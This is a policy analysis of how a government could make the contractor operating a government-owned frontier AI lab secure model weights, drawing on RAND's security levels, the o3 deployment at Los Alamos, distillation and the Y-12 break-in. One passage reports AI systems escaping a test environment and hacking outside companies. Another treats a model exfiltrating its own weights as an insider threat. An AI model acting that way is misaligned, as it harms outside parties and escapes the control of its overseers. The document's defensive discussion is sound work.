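# Contract loss versus federal requirements as ways to secure model weights at a contractor-run government AI lab

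## How a contractor-run government lab works and who would protect the weights

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns in training and uses to produce its output. A model like those behind ChatGPT has many billions of weights, stored in ordinary computer files, and a much smaller program applies them to whatever a user types. Anyone who copies the files and has enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's permission, and possibly without the developer knowing.

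The United States government owns several laboratories that do secret work, including all its nuclear weapons laboratories, and pays outside organisations to run them. If it came to own a frontier AI lab, one that trains models about as capable as any in existence, it might well do the same. A company's employees would then produce the weights and handle them every day, and the government would need a way to make that company protect the weights.

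### Why a government would guard the weights

Weights carry what a model has learned even when the training data are not shared. The three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, used this to build a prototype language model together, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. Each laboratory has data it cannot readily show the others, so each trained the model on its own machines and shared only the updated weights. Software averaged the three sets into one, which the laboratories took back for the next round of training. Even among these laboratories, the exchange required a memorandum of understanding on how weights could move between them.

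Building a model from scratch on industry's scale can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation. Copying one costs almost nothing by comparison. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and copying it leaves the original in place.

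That gap in cost explains why rival states are interested. Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, argues in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* that the American lead in computing power makes unreleased weights and training data high-value targets, because a lagging country can speed up its own programme by stealing them. He cites warnings from FBI officials that China and other states are targeting American AI firms. The research organisation RAND grades the protection of weights on a scale from SL1 to SL5, and such states are the attackers at the top of that scale.

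A government would also want to control who uses the model. Companies normally let customers send text to a model and receive its replies over the internet, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company can then refuse a dangerous request or close an account. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told congressional leaders in May 2026 that frontier systems' ability to threaten critical infrastructure had risen sharply from one model generation to the next, and that OpenAI offers its most advanced cyber models to organisations with verified responsibility for cyber defence. He was urging Congress to fix a shortage of government computing capacity for models like OpenAI's, so he had a reason to stress their power. Restricted release of any kind works only while outsiders lack the weights.

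### The contractor-operated arrangement

At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, for example, the federal government owns the site, the buildings and the supercomputers. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, hires an operator to manage them. The current operator is Triad National Security, LLC, which the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the nonprofit research organisation Battelle formed for the purpose. The scientists, system administrators and guards work for the operator and its subcontractors and are not civil servants.

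One reason for the arrangement is that an operator can recruit from the same pool as industry. Federal pay rules cap salaries, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that new PhDs joining AI companies often receive twice the cap that applies to most government workers, while senior researchers receive five times as much or more. The usual legal form is the federally funded research and development centre, such as Los Alamos, which does research for a sponsoring agency when existing sources cannot meet the need. The operator must be an autonomous organisation or a clearly separate unit of a larger one. It must run the centre in the public interest, have no organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose the centre's affairs to the sponsor. The legal form does not determine who owns the premises, and some centres occupy buildings that belong to the university or company that runs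 them.

In research, the sponsor sets goals and the laboratory chooses methods. An expert panel at the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose work the Federation summarises, thought the best sponsors keep to this division. NASA, for instance, decided to send a new rover to Mars and gave the job of building and operating it to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages. The Energy Department moved some way from this ideal when, after concerns about how it managed its laboratories, it changed its approach to allow more oversight. It then drew complaints of micromanagement.

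Security follows a stricter division of labour. The Energy Department issues directives on guards, clearances, classified information and computer networks, and the contract binds the operator to the directives it lists. The operator turns them into a plan for its site, carries out the plan and is responsible for the result. Federal officials based at the site review the plan and monitor the work. Similarly, at a government-owned AI lab, a federal rule might specify who may copy weights, the operator would write procedures to apply it, and engineers would follow those procedures.

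The operator pays the laboratory's staff and suppliers with federal funds, within an agreed budget and under rules on which costs are allowable. Unlike a contractor that charges a set price, it does not keep unspent money. It earns its return from a fee that the government pays on top of these costs. Some of the fee may be fixed, and the rest is at-risk fee, which depends on how the government rates the operator's performance that year.

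The Energy Department typically awards a laboratory contract for five years, with options to extend it to as many as ten. Triad's contract began on those terms in 2018. A research centre also has a sponsoring agreement with its agency, which lasts at most five years before renewal. When an operator leaves, the site and most of the workforce remain.

### What cost reimbursement does to the operator's incentives

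A private company that pays for its own security can save money by hiring fewer guards. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government covers the cost of guards, locked server rooms and monitoring equipment, so the operator doesn't increase its profit by skimping on them, as long as the costs are allowable and the budget has room for them.

The operator can save time by skimping on security. Suppose a rule requires a second person to approve every transfer of model files, and this takes each of 1,000 researchers 15 minutes a day. The laboratory loses 250 hours daily, roughly the work of 31 full-time people. The government pays the researchers' salaries whether they are working or waiting, but it also rates the operator on what the laboratory achieves, and frustrated researchers may leave for a company with fewer delays. The operator is therefore tempted to relax measures that slow researchers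 down, such as requiring a second approval, keeping machines off the internet, and limiting who may access the weights.

Congress, however, appropriates only a limited sum each year, and if security and research share the same funds, hiring a guard can mean going without a scientist. Even then, the operator loses research rather than profit, since it could not have kept the money it saved on security. So if the government offered only to pay for more security, it would remove an obstacle that hardly affects the operator.

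### The nearest existing case

No government-owned frontier AI lab is publicly known to exist in the United States. According to CSIS, private firms have driven frontier AI, whereas nuclear weapons and the early internet developed largely under the Department of Defense. Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division at Los Alamos, made a similar point in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026), telling Joshua Keating, "We find ourselves not in a leadership role here."

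The laboratories do train models, though on a smaller scale and mostly for science. The weapons laboratories have a joint prototype, and Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago developed AuroraGPT in-house. Jamison (2026), in *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community*, reports that Argonne now serves AuroraGPT to researchers alongside models from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The three companies have published the weights of their models that Argonne serves, so a thief would gain nothing by taking Argonne's copies. Congress has also given the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to build AI models with industry, which is within the range the Federation of American Scientists gives for the cost of training a single large model.

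The closest thing to frontier weights held by a government laboratory's operator is an OpenAI model at Los Alamos. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in January that it would install OpenAI's latest reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on its Venado supercomputer. Researchers from all three weapons laboratories would share the machine, which was to move to a classified network. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) added that the company would deploy the model with Microsoft and that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would consult on safety, with a selective review of how the laboratories used the model in nuclear work.

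According to Vox, OpenAI's representatives arrived at the laboratory in May 2025 with an armed escort, carrying the weights of its o3 model in locked metal briefcases. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the internet. Scientists first used the model for many kinds of research, and Venado was then moved to the secure network so that they could apply the model to weapons. Vox dates the move to August, while a notice of 28 August from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) puts it "earlier this year" and confirms that o3 was by then running on Venado. The notice lists the study of ageing plutonium and protection against biological threats among its uses.

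The installation was apparently still in use in early 2026. When Keating visited in January, Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told him he was surprised by how fast people had come to depend on the model. In his May letter, Lehane still cited o3, calling it "then-frontier", and described Los Alamos as an exception in a government that had underinvested in such capacity. Neither Grider nor Lehane mentioned a newer model. Los Alamos is due to receive two more AI supercomputers, Mission and Vision, with full deployment in 2027 and 2028, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026). The department did not mention OpenAI when it announced them.

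Venado shows that a contractor-run site can take in a company's secret weights and run them on a classified network, but it is a limited guide to a government-owned frontier lab for two reasons. First, OpenAI trained o3 elsewhere and kept selling access to it, so copies remained on commercial servers, and a thief could go after those without breaking into a weapons laboratory. CSIS warns that attackers will turn to the less secure partner as the laboratories harden their own systems. Second, Los Alamos received a finished model. Scientists there can query o3 from their desks without handling the weight files. In a lab that trains frontier models, engineers save new versions of the weights throughout training, move them between machines, test them and alter them. Far more people and programs need access, and every restriction on that access slows the lab's main work.

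It is also unclear who would be held accountable if someone stole the weights. The government owns Venado, Triad's staff run it under federal rules, and OpenAI made the model. When the laboratory and OpenAI announced their partnership, they did not say which of them would bear the consequences of a theft.

### A proposed National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed something closer to a government AI lab, though still not a frontier one. It wants the Department of Commerce to sponsor a National AI Laboratory, established within two years as a federally funded research centre. The department would choose an operator, perhaps a nonprofit or a university. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office within Commerce that already evaluates AI models, would provide the expertise to judge the operator's work.

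The Federation sketches a prototype laboratory with some dozens of staff and a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, it points to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. A laboratory of either size would probably not train models that rival those of the leading companies. It would mainly measure models trained by others, look for security flaws in them and advise on standards and export controls, though it might build small models for its own experiments. The Federation's discussion of security covers weaknesses in the models and clearances for some staff, but not how the laboratory would guard any secret weights that a company lent it for testing.

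In its proposal, the Federation concedes that industry pays well and expects the laboratory to attract people with the freedom to choose important problems, the right to publish, and the chance to do public service. It observes that many senior researchers already accept much lower salaries at universities for that freedom. An operator recruiting on these terms would be more tempted than most to put convenience ahead of security, because strict control of weights reduces the freedom it offers in place of a higher salary. Researchers might not be allowed, for example, to take files home or publish details that would help a thief.

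### Four instruments

The government has four main ways of pressing an operator to protect the weights, and a single contract can contain all of them.

Operator replacement means ending an operator's contract early, declining to extend it, or awarding the next contract to someone else. The laboratory keeps operating under new management, as the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee did when it changed operators in 2014, two years after protesters broke in.

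Binding standards are security rules that the operator must follow under the contract or federal regulation. A rule may be prescriptive, specifying the measure and how to use it, or outcome-based, specifying what the operator must prevent and letting the operator choose how.

In a federal inspection, government officials or specialists working for them check the operator's security themselves instead of relying on its statement that it complies. They may examine records and equipment or run adversarial tests, in which a team tries to break in as an attacker would.

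Fees and fines let the government tie money to security performance without replacing the operator. It can pay less of the at-risk fee after a poor year, or fine the operator for breaking a specific rule.

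## How the threat to weights differs from the threat to a nuclear site

A government can punish an operator for a theft only if it learns of the theft and can connect it to something the operator did or failed to do. At a site that stores plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the metals used in nuclear bombs, a central worry is that someone will get in and carry some away. A thief may be able to copy model weights without going near the building, and the originals stay in place, so nothing is missing afterward.

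### Missing metal and copied files

If a thief removes a few kilograms of plutonium from a vault, the next inventory will come up short, and radiation detectors at the gate may catch the thief before that. Copying model weights leaves the original file in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The only trace may be in the logs of file access and network traffic, which a skilled intruder can sometimes erase.

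| | Nuclear material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone notice the loss? | Usually, because the stock no longer matches the records | Only if monitoring catches the copying or the copy turns up elsewhere |
| How soon? | At once if an alarm sounds, otherwise at the next count | Anything from minutes to years, or never |
| Is the original gone? | Yes | No |
| Can the owner recover it? | Yes, until the thief uses or disperses it | No, since other copies may exist |
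| Can the government trace the fault to the operator? | Often, because the operator had custody of the missing object | Often not, because the thief may have come in through a supplier, a chip or another holder's copy |

The nuclear column describes well-run storage of nuclear material. A plant that handles uranium as powder or liquid cannot measure its stock exactly, so an insider who takes a little at a time may stay within the margin of error. Nuclear laboratories also hold weapon designs, which a spy can copy as easily as weights, and intruders have repeatedly broken into the laboratories' networks.

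Someone who steals plutonium must still build a weapon, and police who recover the metal first can prevent most of the harm. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only two more things, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the main reference on the subject. One is computing power, which for a leading model of the time cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The other is the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, which the thief might infer from the weights themselves. Police who recover a drive containing the weights can't tell how many other copies exist.

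Fault is also harder to establish when weights are stolen. When plutonium disappears from a vault, investigators can ask which of the operator's guards, locks and records failed. A thief who wants weights may exploit a flaw in a chip that the government chose, or use a supplier's password. If the model came from a company, as o3 did at Los Alamos, the thief may have copied the company's files rather than the laboratory's.

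RAND notes that most intrusions by the best-resourced hacking groups go on for years before anyone discovers them. So under a five-year contract, the responsible operator might have left before the government discovered the theft.

The penalty an operator should expect after a theft is the value of its contract, multiplied by the chance that the government finds out in time and by the chance that it then blames the operator. Nobody knows the real chances, but with invented figures of 90 and 80 per cent for plutonium, the expected penalty is 72 per cent of the contract's value. With 20 and 30 per cent for weights, the same clause carries an expected penalty of 6 per cent, a twelfth as much. An operator that expects to lose its contract if a theft is discovered also has a reason not to look for one.

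### Attackers, routes and security levels

To work out what protecting weights would take, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by their money, skill and existing access, and listed 38 routes to the weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes against real systems.

Attackers could steal model weights by exploiting weaknesses familiar from any office, such as out-of-date software and weak passwords. They could also bribe an employee, read the faint electromagnetic signals that computers give off, or find a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server. Some might attempt an armed break-in, so the guards and fences of a nuclear site would still be useful. Some of the equipment is cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

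The experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company. Eight of the 38 routes were probably feasible only for state-level attackers, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook all eight. Strong defenses on one route do not make up for weak defenses on another, because a thief needs only one way in.

From this work RAND derived its five security levels. Each includes everything in the levels below it.

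| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | A log of who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers and off laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Staff use the weights through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
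| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights sit on a completely isolated network |

At SL3, a lab keeps the weights in a few central places, and researchers can't make extra copies for convenience. Most researchers can send the model inputs and receive its outputs but can't read the weights. Those who need to read them work on isolated computers in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device. RAND suggests letting no more than 50 people into such a room and no more than 20 make copies. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The lab also needs two independent layers of defence, so that either should hold if the other fails completely.

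SL5 raises the number of layers to eight. Except for copies in production use, the weights have no connection to the outside world, and everyone who goes near them is supervised. The lab makes its own software and hardware or gets them from an extremely reliable source. It protects the weights as strictly as the government protects its most closely held intelligence. It also accepts long interruptions, because engineers may not plug in an outside device to find the fault when a critical system breaks down.

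RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND offers the levels as a guide to judgement, not a standard. A lab could adopt every SL5 measure and still not know whether it would withstand the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

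### Work since 2024, and what developers claim

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, wants AI labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

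In this design, the lab's whole network is cut off from outside networks. The weights are stored in "enclaves" on this network, each in a single building, where machines run only code that the lab has tested and signed. Researchers elsewhere on the network can use the model without having access to the weight files.

Thiergart and colleagues do not settle whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5 without government involvement. A contractor-run government lab would start with an advantage because its operator could require federal security clearances. Government contractors can also obtain encryption equipment that the National Security Agency (NSA) has certified to a higher standard than the draft requires.

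RAND has extended its framework to the research ideas behind the models. Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways these ideas could leak and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough. An operator could keep every weight file safe and still lose much of what a rival would need to train a similar model.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published an unusually specific account of its defences. It described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, and said the controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed what this level of protection covers, excluding all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, whom a government-owned lab would particularly want to stop. The previous wording had excluded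 only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, largely to measure how much the security would reduce productivity, and that it had not focused on equally strict physical controls. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, although in May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It says its protections should stop most attackers who try to steal weights, but that it cannot promise how effective they will be against future attackers.

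Outsiders' estimates are similar. The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. In the talk *Security*, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops, which would fail SL2. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi notes that Anthropic names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, but he doubts that the company's own commitments will get it to that level. All of these are self-descriptions or informed guesses, and none comes from an outside inspection with published results.

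### How long the files take to leave

The large size of weights does help the defender. The one-terabyte file from the earlier example contains 8 trillion bits, so it takes 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes, to leave over a fast data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second. If the lab limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, a thousandth of that rate, the transfer takes just over nine days.

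Nine days is long enough for a security team to notice a strange, steady flow of data and cut the connection. But if nobody looks at the traffic for two weeks, the thief still gets the file. Anthropic combines limits of this kind with monitoring, and its systems can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. It hopes to lower the rates until a thief would find it very hard to finish before being caught.

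A much lower limit on outgoing data can work without anyone watching for theft. RAND describes an arrangement in which a server holding the weights can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, sending out a terabyte would take about 285 years, by which time the model would be worthless. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if every other defence has failed and nobody has detected the attempt. Someone still has to check that the hardware is in place and that no other cable bypasses it.

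Stealing the weights takes less time if the thief doesn't need the whole file. A compressed copy with half a byte per weight can work nearly as well, and a fraction of some models might be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full file. For SL4, its example is a hardware limit that lets out no more than 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. At that rate, a full terabyte would take 20 years to remove, but a tenth of it would take only two. RAND also suggests giving researchers a monthly allowance of one gigabyte each, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. An intruder who took over all 50 could remove a tenth of a terabyte in two months. These limits only slow a thief down, so the lab still needs to detect the theft before it is complete.

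The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and badly disruptive. The disruption would be greatest in a lab that trains models across several sites, because training machines exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues would require such labs to use encrypted drives to move large amounts of data between enclaves, and they concede that this may rule out some kinds of training. Drives holding an entire model would also regularly leave the building with permission, and the operator would have to count, seal and escort them, much as it would containers of plutonium.

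### Insiders, suppliers and AI systems

Limits on network traffic do little to stop an employee who has authorized access. RAND reports that the experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. It cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

A recent case shows what a foreign approach to an insider might look like. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. A court filing describes regular contact between the engineer and a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. The charge does not concern weights, and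 no court has ruled on it.

The same article reports that OpenAI staff had warned managers for years that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive technical information fairly easily. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI told The Indian Express that it invests heavily in defence against insiders and states, and a person familiar with the matter said that in August it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. The operator of a government lab would face similar pressure to move quickly, because it would be rated on its research.

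Attackers can also get in through suppliers, whose security the operator only partly controls. At SL3, any supplier whose staff or software could reach sensitive material must be about as secure as the lab itself. This is hard to arrange with AI chip makers. Thiergart and colleagues report that current commercial chips fall short of SL5, partly because their makers do not design them to resist physical tampering, and that new security features take years to develop. Contractors can create gaps too. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used Mythos Preview, a model on limited release, in April 2026 through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. There is no suggestion that the group obtained the weights.

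AI has begun to do some of the attackers' work. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes how the security company Symantec set up a decoy AI service in 2026 and captured the full instructions of an attack tool that tried to use it. The tool looks for AI models left open to the internet and uses them to plan and carry out break-ins, for up to 100,000 steps without human input. The owner of the hijacked model pays for the computing. Symantec's researchers recognised each technique, but thought that combining them lowered the skill needed for a large campaign.

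If that continues, RAND's classes of attacker will need revising. RAND scored what each class could do in 2024 and warned that the scores might change. A gang with a capable AI model might now manage an attack that required a larger and better-trained team in 2024. If a contract fixed a list of defences at the start of a five-year term, the list could be out of date well before the end.

The attacker may also be one of the lab's own models. In July 2026 OpenAI was investigating how its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). Anthropic has also reported that its agents broke into outside systems, and Meta and Google say they have seen similar behaviour (Alper, Reuters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées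 dans l'IA*).

Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might copy its own weights out of the lab as a kind of insider. They argue that most defences against states would also help against such a model, though their draft contains no measures designed specifically for this case. Anthropic plans to keep central records of its critical development work by January 2027 and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. If a model at a contractor-run lab sent out its own weights, it would be difficult to assign fault, because the operator would have trained the model, but perhaps with methods and safeguards that the government had approved.

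### Distillation

A competitor can imitate a model without access to its weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes distillation, in which a competitor sends the model a great many questions and uses the answers to train a different model. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the federal cyber-defence agency CISA warned that six AI firms based in China had done this on an industrial scale. The targets were Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Two months later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rested on capabilities extracted from American models.

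Distillation gives the imitator a model that behaves in some ways like the original but has its own weights. RAND includes it among its 38 routes because it counts mimicry as well as copying, but the defences against the two have little in common. A sealed enclave does nothing to stop someone who only needs the model's answers. The lab has to detect accounts that ask suspiciously many questions, or suspicious kinds of questions, and shut them off.

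The operator's responsibility also differs. If a government-owned lab offered its model to other agencies and to companies, the government would probably decide who could use it and, in doing so, accept some risk of distillation. It could fairly hold the operator responsible for failing to spot abnormal use, but could not treat every imitation of the model as proof that the operator had let the weights leak.

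### Known thefts, and the ones nobody would see

Few thefts of weights are publicly known. RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably. It cites a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. People learned of both leaks because the models were circulating openly, whereas a spy service would have every reason to keep its copy secret.

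On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for details of their defences. Alper, who reported on the letters for Reuters, noted many reports of distillation by Chinese companies but few known cases of weight theft. The companies did not immediately respond to her request for comment, and none appears to have answered Khanna in public since. At a hearing in early December, Khanna said that AI companies would not regulate themselves, according to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026).

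Some people go further and say that states may already be stealing frontier weights unnoticed, which is plausible. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If the leading companies are at about SL3, their defences are designed for criminals and insiders, and the states most interested in the weights are two classes of attacker above that.

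The distillation campaigns are some evidence that the firms behind them do not have the weights of Claude or GPT, since a firm that had them would have less need to query those models on an industrial scale. But the campaigns are little evidence about what an intelligence agency might hold. The agency could keep stolen weights for its own use without telling the country's AI firms, which would then go on distilling as before.

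The lack of known thefts is also weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has stolen frontier weights, and an 80 per cent chance that such a theft would stay secret. If she has heard of none, she should lower her estimate only to about 17 per cent. She would have the same difficulty judging an operator by its record, because an operator that had lost the weights without noticing would report no thefts, just like one that had kept them safe.

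## Replacing the operator

A government cannot watch every engineer who handles the weights, so it might rely on the threat of ending the operator's contract. Employers use the threat of dismissal in a similar way when they cannot see how hard their staff are working, and economists have studied when it succeeds.

### The threat of dismissal

*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) sets out the classic model of dismissal as a threat. Workers find effort unpleasant and can shirk, but the employer fires anyone it catches. If a fired worker could immediately get an equally good job, the worker would lose nothing by being dismissed, and everyone would shirk. The threat works only when the job is worth more to the worker than whatever follows it.

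The model gives the size of the gap exactly. A worker makes the effort if

*w* ≥ *u* + *e* × (1 + (*r* + *b*) / *q*)

Here *w* is the yearly wage, *u* is what a year out of the job is worth to the worker, *e* is the yearly burden of the effort, and *r* is the interest rate at which the worker discounts the future. Jobs end for reasons unrelated to shirking at a yearly rate *b*, and the employer catches shirkers at a yearly rate *q*.

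Here the operator takes the place of the worker, and its fee takes the place of the wage. Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent and contracts last ten years on average, which makes *b* 0.1. If the government takes an average of one year to discover slack security, *q* is 1, and the fee must exceed what the operator's owners could earn elsewhere by more than 1.15 times the yearly cost of good security. If discovery takes 20 years on average, *q* is 0.05 and the multiple rises to 4, so a government that is poor at finding lapses must pay far more for the same care.

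The threat of replacement also weakens when the job will soon end anyway. Shapiro and Stiglitz observe that a worker in that position "might as well cheat on the firm". An operator in the last year of its contract similarly has little to lose, unless its record affects whether it wins future contracts.

The model leaves out that exception by assuming that all workers are alike, so a dismissed worker carries no stigma. Federal agencies normally weigh a company's past performance when they choose between bidders, so dismissal should hurt an operator more than it hurts a worker in the model. However, the model also assumes that the employer has a queue of equally good applicants, while few organisations can run a nuclear weapons plant or a frontier AI lab. An operator that knows this may doubt that the government would carry out its threat.

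### What the threat is worth

Two more factors turn the earlier calculation of the operator's expected penalty into a rough formula for the yearly deterrent:

yearly deterrent = reduction in the chance of a breach × chance of detection × chance of blame × chance of termination × value of the contract

The first factor is how much the operator's extra effort would lower the annual chance of a breach. The result is the most a purely self-interested operator would give up each year, in money or lost research, to make that effort. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe a real contract.

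| | Visible intrusion | Covert copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the yearly chance of a breach | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance that the government detects the breach | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chance that it blames the operator | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance that it then ends the contract | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of the contract to the operator | $300 million | $300 million |
| Yearly deterrent | $12 million | $1.5 million |

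The operator has an eighth as much reason to guard against the covert copy. The lower chance of detection reduces the deterrent by a factor of five, and the lower chance of blame reduces it by a further factor of 1.6. To restore the deterrent to $12 million by enlarging the contract alone, the government would have to make the contract worth $2.4 billion to the operator. The 50 per cent assumed for blame may also be too high. With the 30 per cent used earlier for stolen weights, the deterrent falls to $0.9 million.

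The earlier example of a rule requiring a second approval for every transfer of model files used up the time of about 31 full-time researchers. If the operator values each of them at $300,000 a year, the rule costs it about $9.3 million in research. If the rule alone achieves the whole reduction of 0.10, the operator would enforce it with a deterrent of $12 million but not with one of $1.5 million.

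The value of the contract in this formula is what the operator's owners stand to lose, which is much less than the laboratory's budget. In 2013 the NNSA valued a contract to run the Y-12 uranium plant and Pantex, a weapons assembly plant in Texas, at $22.8 billion if it exercised every option. That figure appears in *Nuclear Production Partners LLC; Integrated Nuclear Production Solutions LLC* (2013), a Government Accountability Office ruling on complaints from losing bidders. The winning team's proposed fees, excluding its share of any savings, came to $725.7 million, or about 3 per cent of the total.

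The formula leaves out motives other than money. Managers may care about national security or their own reputations, and a parent company may worry about its contracts elsewhere. The formula also treats the chance of detection as fixed, although the operator can raise or lower it by monitoring its own systems more or less closely.

### The break-in at Y-12

The best-documented test of the threat to replace an operator took place at Y-12, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear protesters cut through three fences around the country's main storage building for bomb-grade uranium, spray-painted slogans on it and splashed it with human blood.

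A month later, the Energy Department's Office of Inspector General described what had gone wrong in its *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). Alarms had sounded, but one guard silenced his without looking outside. Another had the intruders on a movable camera and failed to notice them. Guards who heard hammering on the wall took it for maintenance work. The first officer to arrive told investigators that he saw the protesters only when they approached his vehicle to surrender. A fixed camera covering that stretch of fence had been broken for about six months, although the site planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

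The breach was obvious, but responsibility for it was divided. Under separate NNSA contracts, B&W Y-12, a company owned by Babcock & Wilcox and Bechtel National, operated the plant and maintained its alarms and cameras, while WSI Oak Ridge supplied the guards. The DOE Office of Inspector General concluded that this arrangement split accountability and appeared to have led to conflicting priorities. For instance, the guard company had asked to delay parts of a security upgrade, and the site operator's project manager had put off addressing many of its concerns.

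The government had also contributed to the security failures. During construction, the NNSA dropped a planned barrier around the uranium building. One official said the building was strong enough without it, while others attributed the decision to the budget. In December 2011 the NNSA told the site to plan for a smaller security budget, and the guard company ended nightly interior patrols in response. Federal officials at Y-12 knew about the repair backlog but believed that a new policy of relying on the contractor's own controls barred them from intervening. An operator facing termination could have cited all of this in its defence.

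### Who lost a contract

On 10 August, the NNSA sent B&W Y-12 a show-cause notice, giving it 30 days to explain why its contract should not end. B&W Y-12 sent WSI a similar notice the next day, according to *B&W Y-12 notifies WSI Oak Ridge of possible contract termination* (Huotari, 2012). The NNSA also transferred the guard contract to B&W Y-12, so that one company was responsible for both guards and equipment. On 31 August, two days after a federal inspector reported finding a leaked guard test in a patrol vehicle, B&W Y-12 warned WSI that it might terminate the contract for default.

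B&W Y-12 responded to its own notice on 10 September, saying it had replaced senior managers, repaired and tested the cameras, retrained the guards and begun requiring critical equipment to be repaired within 24 hours. Huotari (2012) reported in *B&W Y-12 says it has made compelling case to keep contract* that the company also pointed to its 12-year record, including higher production.

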